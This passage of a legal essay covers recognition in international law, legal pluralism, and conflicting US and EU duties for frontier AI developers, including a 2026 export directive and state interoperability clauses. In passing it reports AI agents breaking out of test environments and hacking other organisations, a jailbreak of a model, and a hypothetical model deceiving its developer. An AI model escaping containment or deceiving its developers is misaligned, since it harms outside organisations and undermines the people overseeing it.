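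### Whether international law has a rule of recognition

An international rule of recognition would identify the rules of another legal order, which mainly addresses states. National officials would use it alongside their own tests, and the legal orders of California and the EU would remain separate. If governments share such a test despite their rivalries, officials in different legal orders can at least agree on a common source of rules between them.

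The final chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) concludes that international law is law, but that its rules "constitute not a system but a set", because they lack a rule of recognition, a shared test for which rules count as law. There was also no world legislature, and no court could hear a case without the states' consent. Hart rejected two candidates for a rule of recognition. The principle that states must keep their treaties failed because some international obligations, such as those from custom, do not come from treaties. Kelsen's proposal that states should behave as they have customarily behaved only repeated, in Hart's view, that states accept certain rules. Hart did not think international law needed a rule of recognition to be binding. Its rules bind because states accept them as standards and press one another to comply, as in a small community that lives by custom.

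Some of Hart's readers have defended him against the charge of dismissing international law. Lefkowitz (2020) points out that Hart denied only that international law forms a legal system, and thinks few critics would reject this claim once they understood it. Bisogni (2021), in *The Question To Be Faced Is One of Fact*, stresses that Hart treated whether international law has a basic rule as a question of evidence, to be settled by looking at what states do. Hart's answer could therefore be out of date.

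Payandeh argues that it is. In his view, Hart should have asked whether international law performs the same functions as a modern state's courts and legislatures, by whatever means, instead of comparing it with those institutions. The rule of recognition serves to identify valid rules and rank their sources. Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lists the sources the court must apply: treaties, international custom, and general principles of law, with judicial decisions and the work of leading scholars as aids. States and their lawyers use the list well outside that court. Some rules also rank above others. Peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, override any conflicting treaty, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those under other treaties.

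Article 38 cannot be the ultimate rule, because it is part of a treaty, and something else has to make treaties law. Payandeh accepts this and treats the article as a record of sources that states already recognised. His reading fits Hart's theory, in which a written clause can state a rule of recognition but the rule exists only through practice.

Payandeh's best argument concerns rules that nobody practises. If international law were a mere set of rules, each would exist only because states accepted that particular rule. But the UN Charter requires members to make armed forces available to the Security Council, and although they have never done so, lawyers still regard the duty as valid because it is in a ratified treaty. They are identifying it by its source, which is what a rule of recognition allows. Haque reaches a similar result from peremptory norms in his EJIL: Talk! post, since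 a custom that conflicts with one is not law however many states follow it. This evidence makes Hart's verdict hard to maintain today for treaties, but his doubts have more force for custom, where lawyers disagree about what evidence counts.

### Green's two arguments against an international rule of recognition

Green (2022), in *The Precarious Rationality of International Law*, objects to the whole search. He thinks lawyers should not rely on Hart's theory when they argue over what the law requires, though he does not mind sociologists using it to describe international law.

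Green's first argument starts from the legal philosopher Mark Greenberg's premise that legal claims need reasons, so there must be a reason why some facts, such as the signing of a treaty, make law and others do not. The second premise is that facts about what people have done cannot supply that reason, because any record of past conduct fits many incompatible rules. Green illustrates this with a 2012 case in which the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing civil claims in Italian courts over wartime atrocities. He imagines the court ruling for Italy instead, on the ground that a coin toss now determines customary law and Italy won the toss. This ruling is logically consistent with every earlier precedent, because the judges can say that the method changed just before the dispute. Past practice alone therefore does not show why the ruling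 is absurd. The third premise is that a rule of recognition consists entirely of officials' conduct and attitudes. It follows that the rule cannot explain why treaties make law and coin tosses do not.

A defender of Hart can accept most of this without giving up Hart's account. Hart never claimed that a test is good because officials use it. He treated a test's merit as a separate question, about whether the legal order deserves support. A judge who relies on a treaty applies a standard she accepts; she does not argue that her colleagues rely on treaties too. The judges in Green's story depart from the standard that other officials accept, so those officials can criticise the ruling as a mistake. Green would answer that the criticism still needs a reason, and he has a point, since "everyone else does it this way" is weak support when the standard itself is in dispute.

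Green finds the missing reason in values. He credits Lassa Oppenheim, a German-born jurist of the early twentieth century, with the idea that international law exists to serve peace, order and justice. On this view, treaties count because they help states coordinate peacefully and coin tosses would not, which explains why the imagined ruling is absurd. But the problem of many possible rules returns, because a determined court could also claim that peace requires something odd just this once. States also disagree about what justice requires at least as much as about sources. Green's values may well justify a shared test but be unusable as the test itself.

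His second argument is about agreement, and it would apply even if international law were ultimately based on values. A rule of recognition exists only if officials agree on the tests for law, and Green asks how much agreement that takes. If they must agree in the great majority of concrete cases, he argues, international lawyers do not agree enough, because they dispute whether a custom binds a state that never consented to it, whether regional practice can create regional law, and what weight resolutions of the UN General Assembly carry. The US government, for example, complained that the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of the customary laws of war gave too much weight to military manuals and General Assembly resolutions. The complaint concerned what counts as evidence of law, so better facts would not have settled it.

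If agreement on general terms is enough, the rule gives almost no guidance. Green imagines a professor who tells her class that states are bound by "relevant and valid treaties" and leaves without saying more. He adds that a social convention cannot survive constant disagreement over how to follow it, just as a queue cannot exist where people dispute whether pushing in is allowed. Some writers rely instead on a shared feeling among officials that they are applying the same criteria, but that feeling can be mistaken.

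Payandeh had already replied that national legal orders have the same problem. American lawyers disagree about how to interpret the Constitution, and even about whether the people could amend it outside the procedure it lays down. Green answers that this may only show that Hart's theory has trouble with domestic law too. That is fair, but it would imply that the United States has no settled way of identifying its law, which few people would accept.

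Hart's own chapter contains a better reply. In the 1950s South Africa's parliament and courts disagreed about parliament's powers. The courts struck down statutes, and parliament created a special court to reverse those rulings. Hart thought that officials had partly lost their common test, but he noted that most legal business went on as before and that a legal order can survive without complete agreement on every criterion. Agreement can therefore be wide in ordinary cases and absent in a few important ones, a possibility that falls between Green's two alternatives. Green's evidence is mostly about custom and other borderline sources. Payandeh finds little dispute about what makes a treaty valid, and a government that wanted to bind others to rules on frontier AI would almost certainly use a treaty.

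Green's arguments imply that if California and the EU adopted one test, their courts would still have to agree in most cases on how to apply it. The legislators who proposed it would also need better reasons than the fact that other governments use it.

### Recognition by officials and recognition by the public

In Hart's theory, officials recognise that a rule belongs to their legal order. Recent writing on AI governance also uses "recognition" for the public's acceptance that someone is entitled to rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. When governments speak of mutual recognition, they mean accepting each other's rules, approvals or test results.

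A rule can have legal recognition without public support. If most people in France came to think that the Commission had no business supervising AI models, the AI Act would still be valid there. Public support does not make a rule law, either. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about content on the company's platforms and publishes reasoned decisions, but no court would have to treat its rulings as law even if every user accepted them. Abiri, discussing the board, grants that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they cannot show why the company should hold the power at all.

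The two are still connected. Hart's first condition for a legal order is that people generally obey it, even if only out of habit or fear, but they may stop obeying if they think their rulers have no right to rule. Abiri mainly argues that law can help rulers earn the public's belief in that right. He proposes that AI rules be set by bodies the public already regards as authoritative, that these bodies explain the rules in locally familiar terms, and that people have a real chance to challenge decisions.

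Those proposals may count against some ways of sharing criteria. If California accepted a standard written in Brussels, its officials could give it legal force with one valid statute, but Californians might see it as someone else's rule. Abiri draws mostly on social media, search engines and government automation, so his evidence does not show how the public would react to imported rules for frontier developers. A legislature that borrows a standard could lower the risk by debating it openly and letting people challenge its application in local courts, though each court may interpret the shared standard in its own way.

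## Conflicting duties when no authority has the last word

Legal theorists use the term "legal pluralism" when several legal orders claim authority over the same people and share no rule for deciding which prevails. Anthropologists first applied it to colonies where imperial courts and customary tribunals judged the same villagers. Since the 1990s, lawyers have extended it to the European Union and its member states, and to cross-border law generally. The San Francisco developer faces pluralism between California and the EU, but not between California and the federal government, because federal law is supreme over state law and the US Supreme Court can settle conflicts between them.

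### MacCormick, Krisch and Berman on legal pluralism

In articles of the 1990s, the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick built on Hart's theory to argue that the EU and each member state have their own ultimate tests for law, so that when a national constitutional court and the EU's Court of Justice both claim the last word, each can be right by its own test. He saw no logical contradiction, because the two answers belong to different systems, but he did see a practical problem for a person who has a right according to one court and not the other. In *Questioning Sovereignty* (1999) he moved to a milder position, that international law binds both the EU and its members and could supply an arbitrator. That is little help to an AI developer facing conflicting US and EU duties, since the United States and the EU have no treaty that ranks their AI rules.

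Nico Krisch, a German legal scholar, thinks it is often good that no authority has the last word. In *Beyond Constitutionalism* (2010), he opposes writers who want a legal hierarchy above the state, modelled on a national constitution. People disagree about whether a national, European or global public should decide a question, he argues, and a hierarchy would settle that disagreement in favour of one of them. If the question stays open, the rules can adapt, the losing side can keep contesting them, and institutions check one another. His case studies include UN terrorism sanctions and the transatlantic dispute over genetically modified food, and he finds that courts and regulators mostly avoid deciding who has ultimate authority. However, the benefits he describes go mainly to publics and institutions, while much of the burden falls on whoever has to obey both sides in the meantime.

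Paul Schiff Berman, an American law professor, focuses more on procedure. In *Global Legal Pluralism* (2012), he takes overlapping legal authority as given and collects devices that make each community consider the others, such as leeway for national variation, safe harbours, mutual recognition, and conflict-of-laws rules that let a judge apply foreign law unless it offends a fundamental local policy. Of the three accounts, his is the most useful to a legislator, but it helps a company less when the two governments it faces have adopted none of these devices. It gives a judge reasons to take the other side's interests seriously but no rule for deciding which side wins.

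Critics object that pluralism leaves people unable to know their duties. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), listed contradictory rules and rules that demand the impossible among the ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, and two uncoordinated legal orders can produce both. MacCormick's defenders can answer that MacCormick was describing a situation, and that refusing to call it pluralism would not create a superior court. Krisch can't give this answer because he recommends pluralism. He can say that hierarchy provides less certainty than its supporters think, since countries with a supreme court also have unclear and disputed laws.

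The objection also seems to combine two complaints, that developers do not know their duties and that they cannot perform them all. A developer can look up its incident-reporting deadlines in California, New York, Illinois and the EU in an afternoon, so it knows its duties well enough. But it cannot perform two duties that exclude each other, so the seriousness of the objection depends on how often that happens.

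### Three kinds of overlap

Two overlapping duties can be related in three ways. They are duplicates if exactly the same actions comply with both. One is stricter if every action that complies with it also complies with the other, but not the reverse. They are contradictory if no action complies with both.

New York and Illinois both require incident reports within 72 hours, and California's ordinary deadline is laxer, so a developer that reports everywhere within 72 hours meets all three. Obeying the strictest rule therefore keeps a company within the law when duties are duplicates or differ only in strictness. Doing so costs money, and it lets the most demanding legislature shape what happens in places where nobody elected it.

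No statute is the strictest on every duty. Illinois alone requires a yearly independent audit, the EU has the lowest computing threshold, and California has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. A developer subject to several of these laws has to follow the strictest term for each duty, and where each law requires something the other omits, it has to do both. This is possible as long as some course of conduct satisfies both laws.

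A permission in one jurisdiction does not conflict with a prohibition in another. If the EU restricted a model that New York allows, the developer could stop selling it in the EU without breaking any law, because New York does not require anyone to sell it.

Two duties contradict each other when one law requires an act that another prohibits, for example when a developer must publish a document that another government has classified as secret. Being more careful does not help, because complying with one duty means breaching the other. Legislators can prevent some of these conflicts. California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where this is necessary to protect US national security or to comply with federal or state law. The permitted grounds for redaction do not include foreign law, so a Californian publication duty could still conflict with an EU secrecy duty.

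### The US directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 is a version with more safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*).

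The department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that a certain export now needs a licence. Many people wrongly described it as a ban on non-citizens. The department could have approved particular users, and the definition of a foreign person in the export rules excludes lawful residents of the United States as well as citizens, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

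The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN learned that Amazon had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too.

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's country. But a customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. The department could argue that users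 can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review responds that the rules exempt ordinary compiled software, even though engineers can reconstruct the original code from it with enough work. The exemption is a close parallel and probably the best argument against the directive.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. On 26 June, before the case got far, Commerce dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for all exports of both models in a second letter, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. The directive had lasted 18 days and has not been in force since.

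### Whether the American and European duties collided

The EU duty that might have conflicted with the directive is in Article 92 of the AI Act. The text in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information it has obtained from the provider is insufficient. To do so, the Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its legal basis, reasons, deadline and the possible fines, and the provider must then give access.

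The collision never happened because the AI Office gained this power 33 days after Commerce withdrew the directive, so no official in Brussels could have issued a binding request for access in June. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said in May that once the August powers began, the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission publicly objected to the directive on other grounds, arguing that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

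Suppose that Washington issued a similar directive in 2027 for the San Francisco developer's model, and that the AI Office then demanded access. The duties would contradict each other only if several alternatives failed. The developer could apply for a licence, which would resolve the conflict if Commerce granted it before the AI Office's deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts and sets no nationality test, so the Commission could in principle send American experts to work in the United States, though their report to Brussels might itself need a licence. The AI Office could also open the "structured dialogue" that Article 92 provides for and accept internal test results instead of access.

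If all of this failed, giving access would break US law and refusing would break EU law. The company would probably follow US law, because wilful violations of US export controls can bring prison terms of up to 20 years, whereas the EU's penalty is a fine. Its staff and servers are also mostly within reach of American prosecutors. It would still be in breach of its EU duty.

If the developer withdrew its model from the EU, no new duties would arise, but the AI Office could still justify an investigation on the ground that the model had already been placed on the market there. The AI Act's rules for model providers would not apply to a model the developer had never offered in the EU.

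The possibility is less remote than it was in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies, perhaps this month, over incidents in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. So far the Commission has sent only requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the Commission always starts with such requests and that investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In the US, Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

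### How European courts handled rival claims

The German Federal Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice have disagreed about final authority for half a century without either giving way. Their dispute began with a German trading company that lost a deposit because it had not used its export licence for maize in time. In 1970 the Court of Justice held that courts could not test Community law, as EU law was then called, against national constitutions. The German court answered in 1974 that it would check Community law against German fundamental rights *solange*, "as long as", the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights, although it found no violation in the case before it. In 1986, after the Court of Justice had developed its own protection of rights, the German judges reversed the formula. They would not exercise their power of review as long as the Community generally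 protected rights to an essentially comparable standard, but they kept the power.

A government could apply the same technique to AI. Commerce could exempt the AI Office's evaluators from licensing as long as their security stayed comparable to American practice, and keep the right to end the exemption. The developer would then know in advance that it could comply with both sides' rules. But the developer could not demand such an exemption, and an arrangement like this could take years to develop, as the German and European judges took twelve years to get from the first formula to the second.

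In the *Kadi* cases, a duty under the UN Charter conflicted with rights protected by EU law. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets by regulation. Kadi had no chance to see or answer the evidence against him. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because it violated his rights to a defence, to judicial review and to property. The Court stressed that it was reviewing the EU measure, not the UN's decision, and kept the freeze in place for three months so that the Council could repair the defects. The member states' duties under the UN Charter did not change, so a government that unfroze the money to comply with the EU ruling would arguably have breached the Charter. The UN took Kadi off its list in 2012, and the Court ruled for him again in 2013. By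 then the Security Council had created an ombudsperson to hear requests for removal, partly because of the litigation.

Under *Kadi*, the Court of Justice tests outside commands by the EU's own standards, so it would not treat an American order as overriding the AI Act. But the developer could invoke its rights under EU law against the AI Office, and argue that a large fine is disproportionate if the developer could have complied only by committing a crime at home.

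The judgment of 5 May 2020 on the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP) came closer to the developer's problem, because it left an institution with contradictory legal duties. The European Central Bank had been buying government bonds since 2015, and the Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German court held that the bank had not shown that the purchases were proportionate. It also held that the Court of Justice's review was so deficient that it exceeded that court's powers, and that neither the bank's decision nor the Court of Justice's bound Germany. It ordered the Bundesbank, the German central bank, to stop taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank gave adequate reasons, although EU law required the Bundesbank to continue.

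The three months gave everyone time to prevent the collision. The European Central Bank released documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the Bundesbank kept buying. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them the same year after the government affirmed the primacy of EU law, but nobody settled who was right. Critics feared that other governments would copy the German court's defiance for worse reasons, and in 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal did reject parts of the EU treaties.

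The developer would gain most from the delay. If the AI Office set a deadline long enough for a licence decision, or Commerce held its directive until it had spoken to Brussels, most contradictions would disappear before anyone broke the law. The June directive left no time for this. Commerce did not even run an interagency review, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that it did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

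### Comity, foreign compulsion and blocking statutes

Comity is the respect that a court shows for another state's laws and interests without being obliged to. In the United States, it can lead a judge to read a statute narrowly or dismiss a case. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers accused of an antitrust conspiracy argued that British law allowed their conduct. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead by five votes to four, because British law did not require that conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. The Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in *Wood Pulp* (1988), when American exporters pointed out that US law exempted export cartels and the court answered that the exemption did not require anyone to form one.

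Both courts reserved this kind of deference for contradictory duties, so the developer could not use it to avoid the stricter of two deadlines. A real conflict over access would qualify, and such arguments sometimes succeed. In 2021 a federal appeals court in New York threw out a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to fix their export prices.

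Foreign compulsion is a separate defence, available to a defendant that acted on another government's orders. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a US court excused oil companies that had refused to supply a buyer because the Venezuelan government had forbidden it. The defence usually covers conduct on the territory of the government that gave the order. The developer would be running the model and refusing access in the United States, so its defence would be stronger in Luxembourg, where it would plead an American order, than before a US judge, where it would plead a European one.

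Courts in the EU accept a similar defence in competition cases when legislation leaves a company no choice, but none has ruled on whether an American directive would count under the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to consider proportionality when it sets a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. Even a developer with a complete defence to the fine might not be able to keep its model on sale in the EU, because the Commission can separately restrict the model's availability there.

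Good faith helps in such cases. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), Swiss secrecy law kept a company from handing over all the records that a US court had ordered it to produce. The Supreme Court held that the judge should not have dismissed the company's claim, because the company had tried hard to comply and had not caused its own inability to do so. The developer would be wise to apply for the licence at once, tell the AI Office and offer whatever the directive still allowed.

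A blocking statute forbids companies to obey a foreign law. The EU adopted one in 1996 against US sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. Covered companies may not comply with the listed American laws, though the Commission can authorise them to if disobedience would seriously damage their interests. *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) concerned a German telephone company that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank, apparently because it feared for its group's American business, which brought in about half of the group's turnover. The Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applied even if no US authority had ordered the termination. It also required the German judges to weigh the harm to the company and to consider whether the company had asked the Commission for authorisation.

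The statute would not help the developer now, because its list covers only sanctions laws, not the general export rules behind the June directive. It also binds only EU companies and residents, so it would cover the developer's Irish or French subsidiary but not the parent in San Francisco. Adding the export rules to the list would make things worse for the company, since a blocking statute deliberately creates a conflict by forbidding companies to comply with the foreign law. Its supporters hope that the foreign court will then excuse the company or that the foreign government will back down. American courts have not been very receptive to such statutes. In the 1987 *Aérospatiale* case, the Supreme Court held that a French statute against handing evidence to foreign litigants did not stop US judges from ordering its production.

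### Trade threats in place of judgments

Governments also put pressure on each other without going to court. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. The next day President Trump announced an investigation of the EU's trade practices, said the penalties on US companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president tax imports from countries whose trade practices the US government finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

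A tariff does not decide whether Google broke the Digital Markets Act. Trump's announcement has no legal effect on Google's fine, which stands unless the Commission withdraws it or an EU court annuls it. Four months after the announcement, the US trade office was still preparing its investigation, which might also cover digital rules in South Korea and Australia, according to SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, which cites Politico. On 28 November, Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to open the investigation formally.

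The threats may have worked anyway. The Financial Times reported that they had influenced the Commission's handling of American companies for 18 months and had divided its staff over how firmly to enforce the new rules, according to Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*. One official told the newspaper that the Commission avoided needless provocations over technology. Anthony Whelan, its most senior competition official, denied that political pressure kept it from opening investigations. Both statements could be true, because officials can open a case and still time it carefully or ask for less. Outsiders cannot easily tell a softened decision from an ordinary one.

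Governments can also put pressure on individuals. Takvim's *Küresel teknoloji devlerine vergi kıskacı!* reports that in December 2025 the United States banned Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the EU's technology rules, from entering the country.

The balance shifts with elections. After Trump's party lost the midterms in November 2026, diplomats told Politico that many EU countries were less wary of a clash (Chapman, *'Tide is turning'*), and EU leaders revived a plan for a digital levy they had put off for fear of American retaliation. Officials who hesitate to enforce Article 55 may stop hesitating, so a developer that ignored it because it expected Washington to protect it would be taking a considerable risk. Bloomberg expects the planned cases against Anthropic and OpenAI to raise tensions with the United States, and they would be the first real test of whether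 the threats over platform fines extend to the AI Act.

Bargaining between one company and one government can settle a dispute faster than courts or tariffs. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic's offers as the directive ended included giving federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also negotiated its access to Mythos 5, which it got in September after the American restrictions had complicated the talks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that neither ENISA nor the British government's AI testing institute got the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA had no legal claim to the newer model because its access rested on Anthropic's consent. Under Article 92, the AI Office could demand access to a model on the EU market,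 but by December it had not publicly done so.

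## Laws that accept compliance with another government's rules

A government can reduce an overlap without negotiating, by accepting compliance with another government's rule as compliance with its own. This is one-way recognition, because the other government promises nothing in return and need not know about it. In California, for example, an adult visitor may drive on a licence from home, whatever the home state or country does for Californians. The duty to hold a licence still comes from California law. The state has only added another way to satisfy it, and can withdraw that option.

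The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each contain a clause that accepts compliance with federal rules. Law firms call these clauses interoperability provisions.

### California's clause, step by step

The clause can make federal guidance binding in California, and it also covers federal laws and regulations. It is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, the section on incident reporting, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a document only if the document imposes or states standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Voluntary guidance can qualify because a document need only state standards, not impose them. Because the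 clause uses "may", the Office can decline to designate a document that meets both conditions.

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, can then declare that it will rely on the document. California treats the developer as having complied with the reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The developer still has to publish a framework and transparency reports and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, because those duties are in a different section.

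From that point, failing to meet the federal standard violates Californian law. Suppose Congress required developers to report every critical safety incident within 24 hours, and the San Francisco developer declared that it would rely on that rule but then reported a model's deception after 48 hours. The company would have broken both federal and Californian law. Without the declaration, it would have broken only federal law, because California's own deadline is 15 days unless the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text does not indicate that withdrawing the declaration cures an earlier breach.

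Finally, the Office must revoke a designation that no longer meets the conditions. The clause sets no deadline for this, and agencies often take months to change a regulation, so developers could follow a weakened federal rule in the meantime without breaking Californian law. Still, keeping the decision with a Californian agency makes the clause easier to defend against a constitutional challenge. Some state courts have held that a legislature may not adopt another government's future rules in advance, because doing so gives away its lawmaking power.

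Developers save little by avoiding a second form, since it covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. A company that has just lost control of a model will spend far more on the investigation. The bigger benefit is that its staff can work with one definition of an incident and one deadline.

California could also lose information about incidents. The federal document need not require a report to the state, and the clause does not require the developer to send a copy, so the Office might never learn of an incident in San Francisco unless a federal agency passed it on. The Office's yearly public report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents the Office has reviewed.

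### New York's copy requirement and Illinois's wider test

New York copied most of this wording but closed the information gap. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer that relies on a federal standard must send the state office a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. The clause covers only the duty to report incidents, so the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk remain due in New York. As in California, the office can choose whether to designate a federal document, but it must revoke a designation that no longer meets the conditions.

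Section 17 of the Illinois act, in the signed text that the Illinois General Assembly publishes, is broader in effect and harder to satisfy. A federal document must meet several conditions together:

- Its standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
- Its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act".
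- It must require large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

The word "and" joins these conditions, so a federal rule that covered only incident reporting would not qualify, even if it were stricter than Illinois's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires audits. The audit condition already applies in 2027, although the act does not require developers to hire an auditor until 2028.

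The table applies the three clauses to some possible federal rules. It assumes each rule covers the same incidents as the state laws, has a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger and has the required purpose. "Yes" means the state could designate the rule.

| Possible federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 72 hours, nothing else | Yes | Yes | No |
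| Incident reports within 15 days, nothing else | Yes | Probably not, because its deadline is 72 hours | No |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, risk management and yearly independent audits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management and audits without incident reports | No | No | No |

Two parts of the Illinois test are unclear for voluntary guidance. The reporting condition accepts a document that "imposes or states" standards, but the audit condition accepts only one that "requires" audits. Read strictly, the audit condition would exclude all voluntary guidance, even though the section expressly allows the agency to designate guidance documents. A court would probably read "requires" loosely to avoid this result. It is also unclear how closely guidance on managing risk must match the act, which mostly leaves the content of risk management to each developer.

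In Illinois, a developer that relies on a designated federal rule is "deemed in compliance with this Act", not just with one section. Taken literally, this could excuse the developer from filing a disclosure statement, paying its share of the agency's costs and protecting whistleblowers, none of which the federal rule has to cover. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as reaching only the "corresponding requirements", although the clause does not use that phrase. That reading is more sensible because the words "to the extent that" can limit deemed compliance to subjects the federal rule covers.

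The Illinois drafting is weaker when a federal rule changes. The state's emergency management agency has to update the guidance on its website if the conditions are no longer met, but section 17 does not expressly require it to revoke the designation. Deemed compliance lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration, whereas in California and New York it also ends when the state revokes its regulation. Illinois could argue that a rule it has taken off its website is no longer designated, but the developer would reply that only the developer's withdrawal ends the arrangement.

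Failing to meet a designated federal standard also violates the Illinois act, but the section on fines does not list this violation. A developer that met Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline but missed a stricter federal one might therefore break Illinois law without facing a civil penalty.

Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that compliance with federal law satisfies Illinois law if Congress enacts substantially equivalent requirements, but this summary omits the state agency's designation and the developer's declaration. The Illinois agency "shall" designate one or more qualifying documents, which gives developers a better argument for designation than California's "may", but only once a document qualifies.

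### Why no state has designated a federal rule

No state appears to have designated a federal alternative by early December 2026. The page for developers in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the reporting portal and describes the required reports, but lists no federal alternative. New York's clause does not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has opened a registration portal for large developers, run by its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* treats designation in all three states as a future step.

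The main reason is that there is little to designate. Congress has not required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and a general federal duty to report cyberattacks would not match because it would not cover a model that deceives its developer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, ordered by President Trump in June 2026, under which the government examines frontier models before release, but this does not provide for reporting incidents after release.

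Another obstacle is that the federal government has kept its rulebook for frontier models private. The White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). California generally lets an agency incorporate an outside document into a regulation only if the public can obtain it. A designation would also be of little use to smaller developers that had not seen the rules.

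### Whether the White House Accord could qualify

The most prominent candidate is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed on 29 September 2026 by Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI generally. The companies agreed to put technical controls on their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

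The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies have since accepted. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary.

The January standards do not qualify in California or New York because companies write them. A White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which most naturally means six companies' own rules. A company's internal rule is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document, even if the White House set the date for it. Being voluntary would not disqualify the standards,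 since the clauses in both states accept guidance that only states standards.

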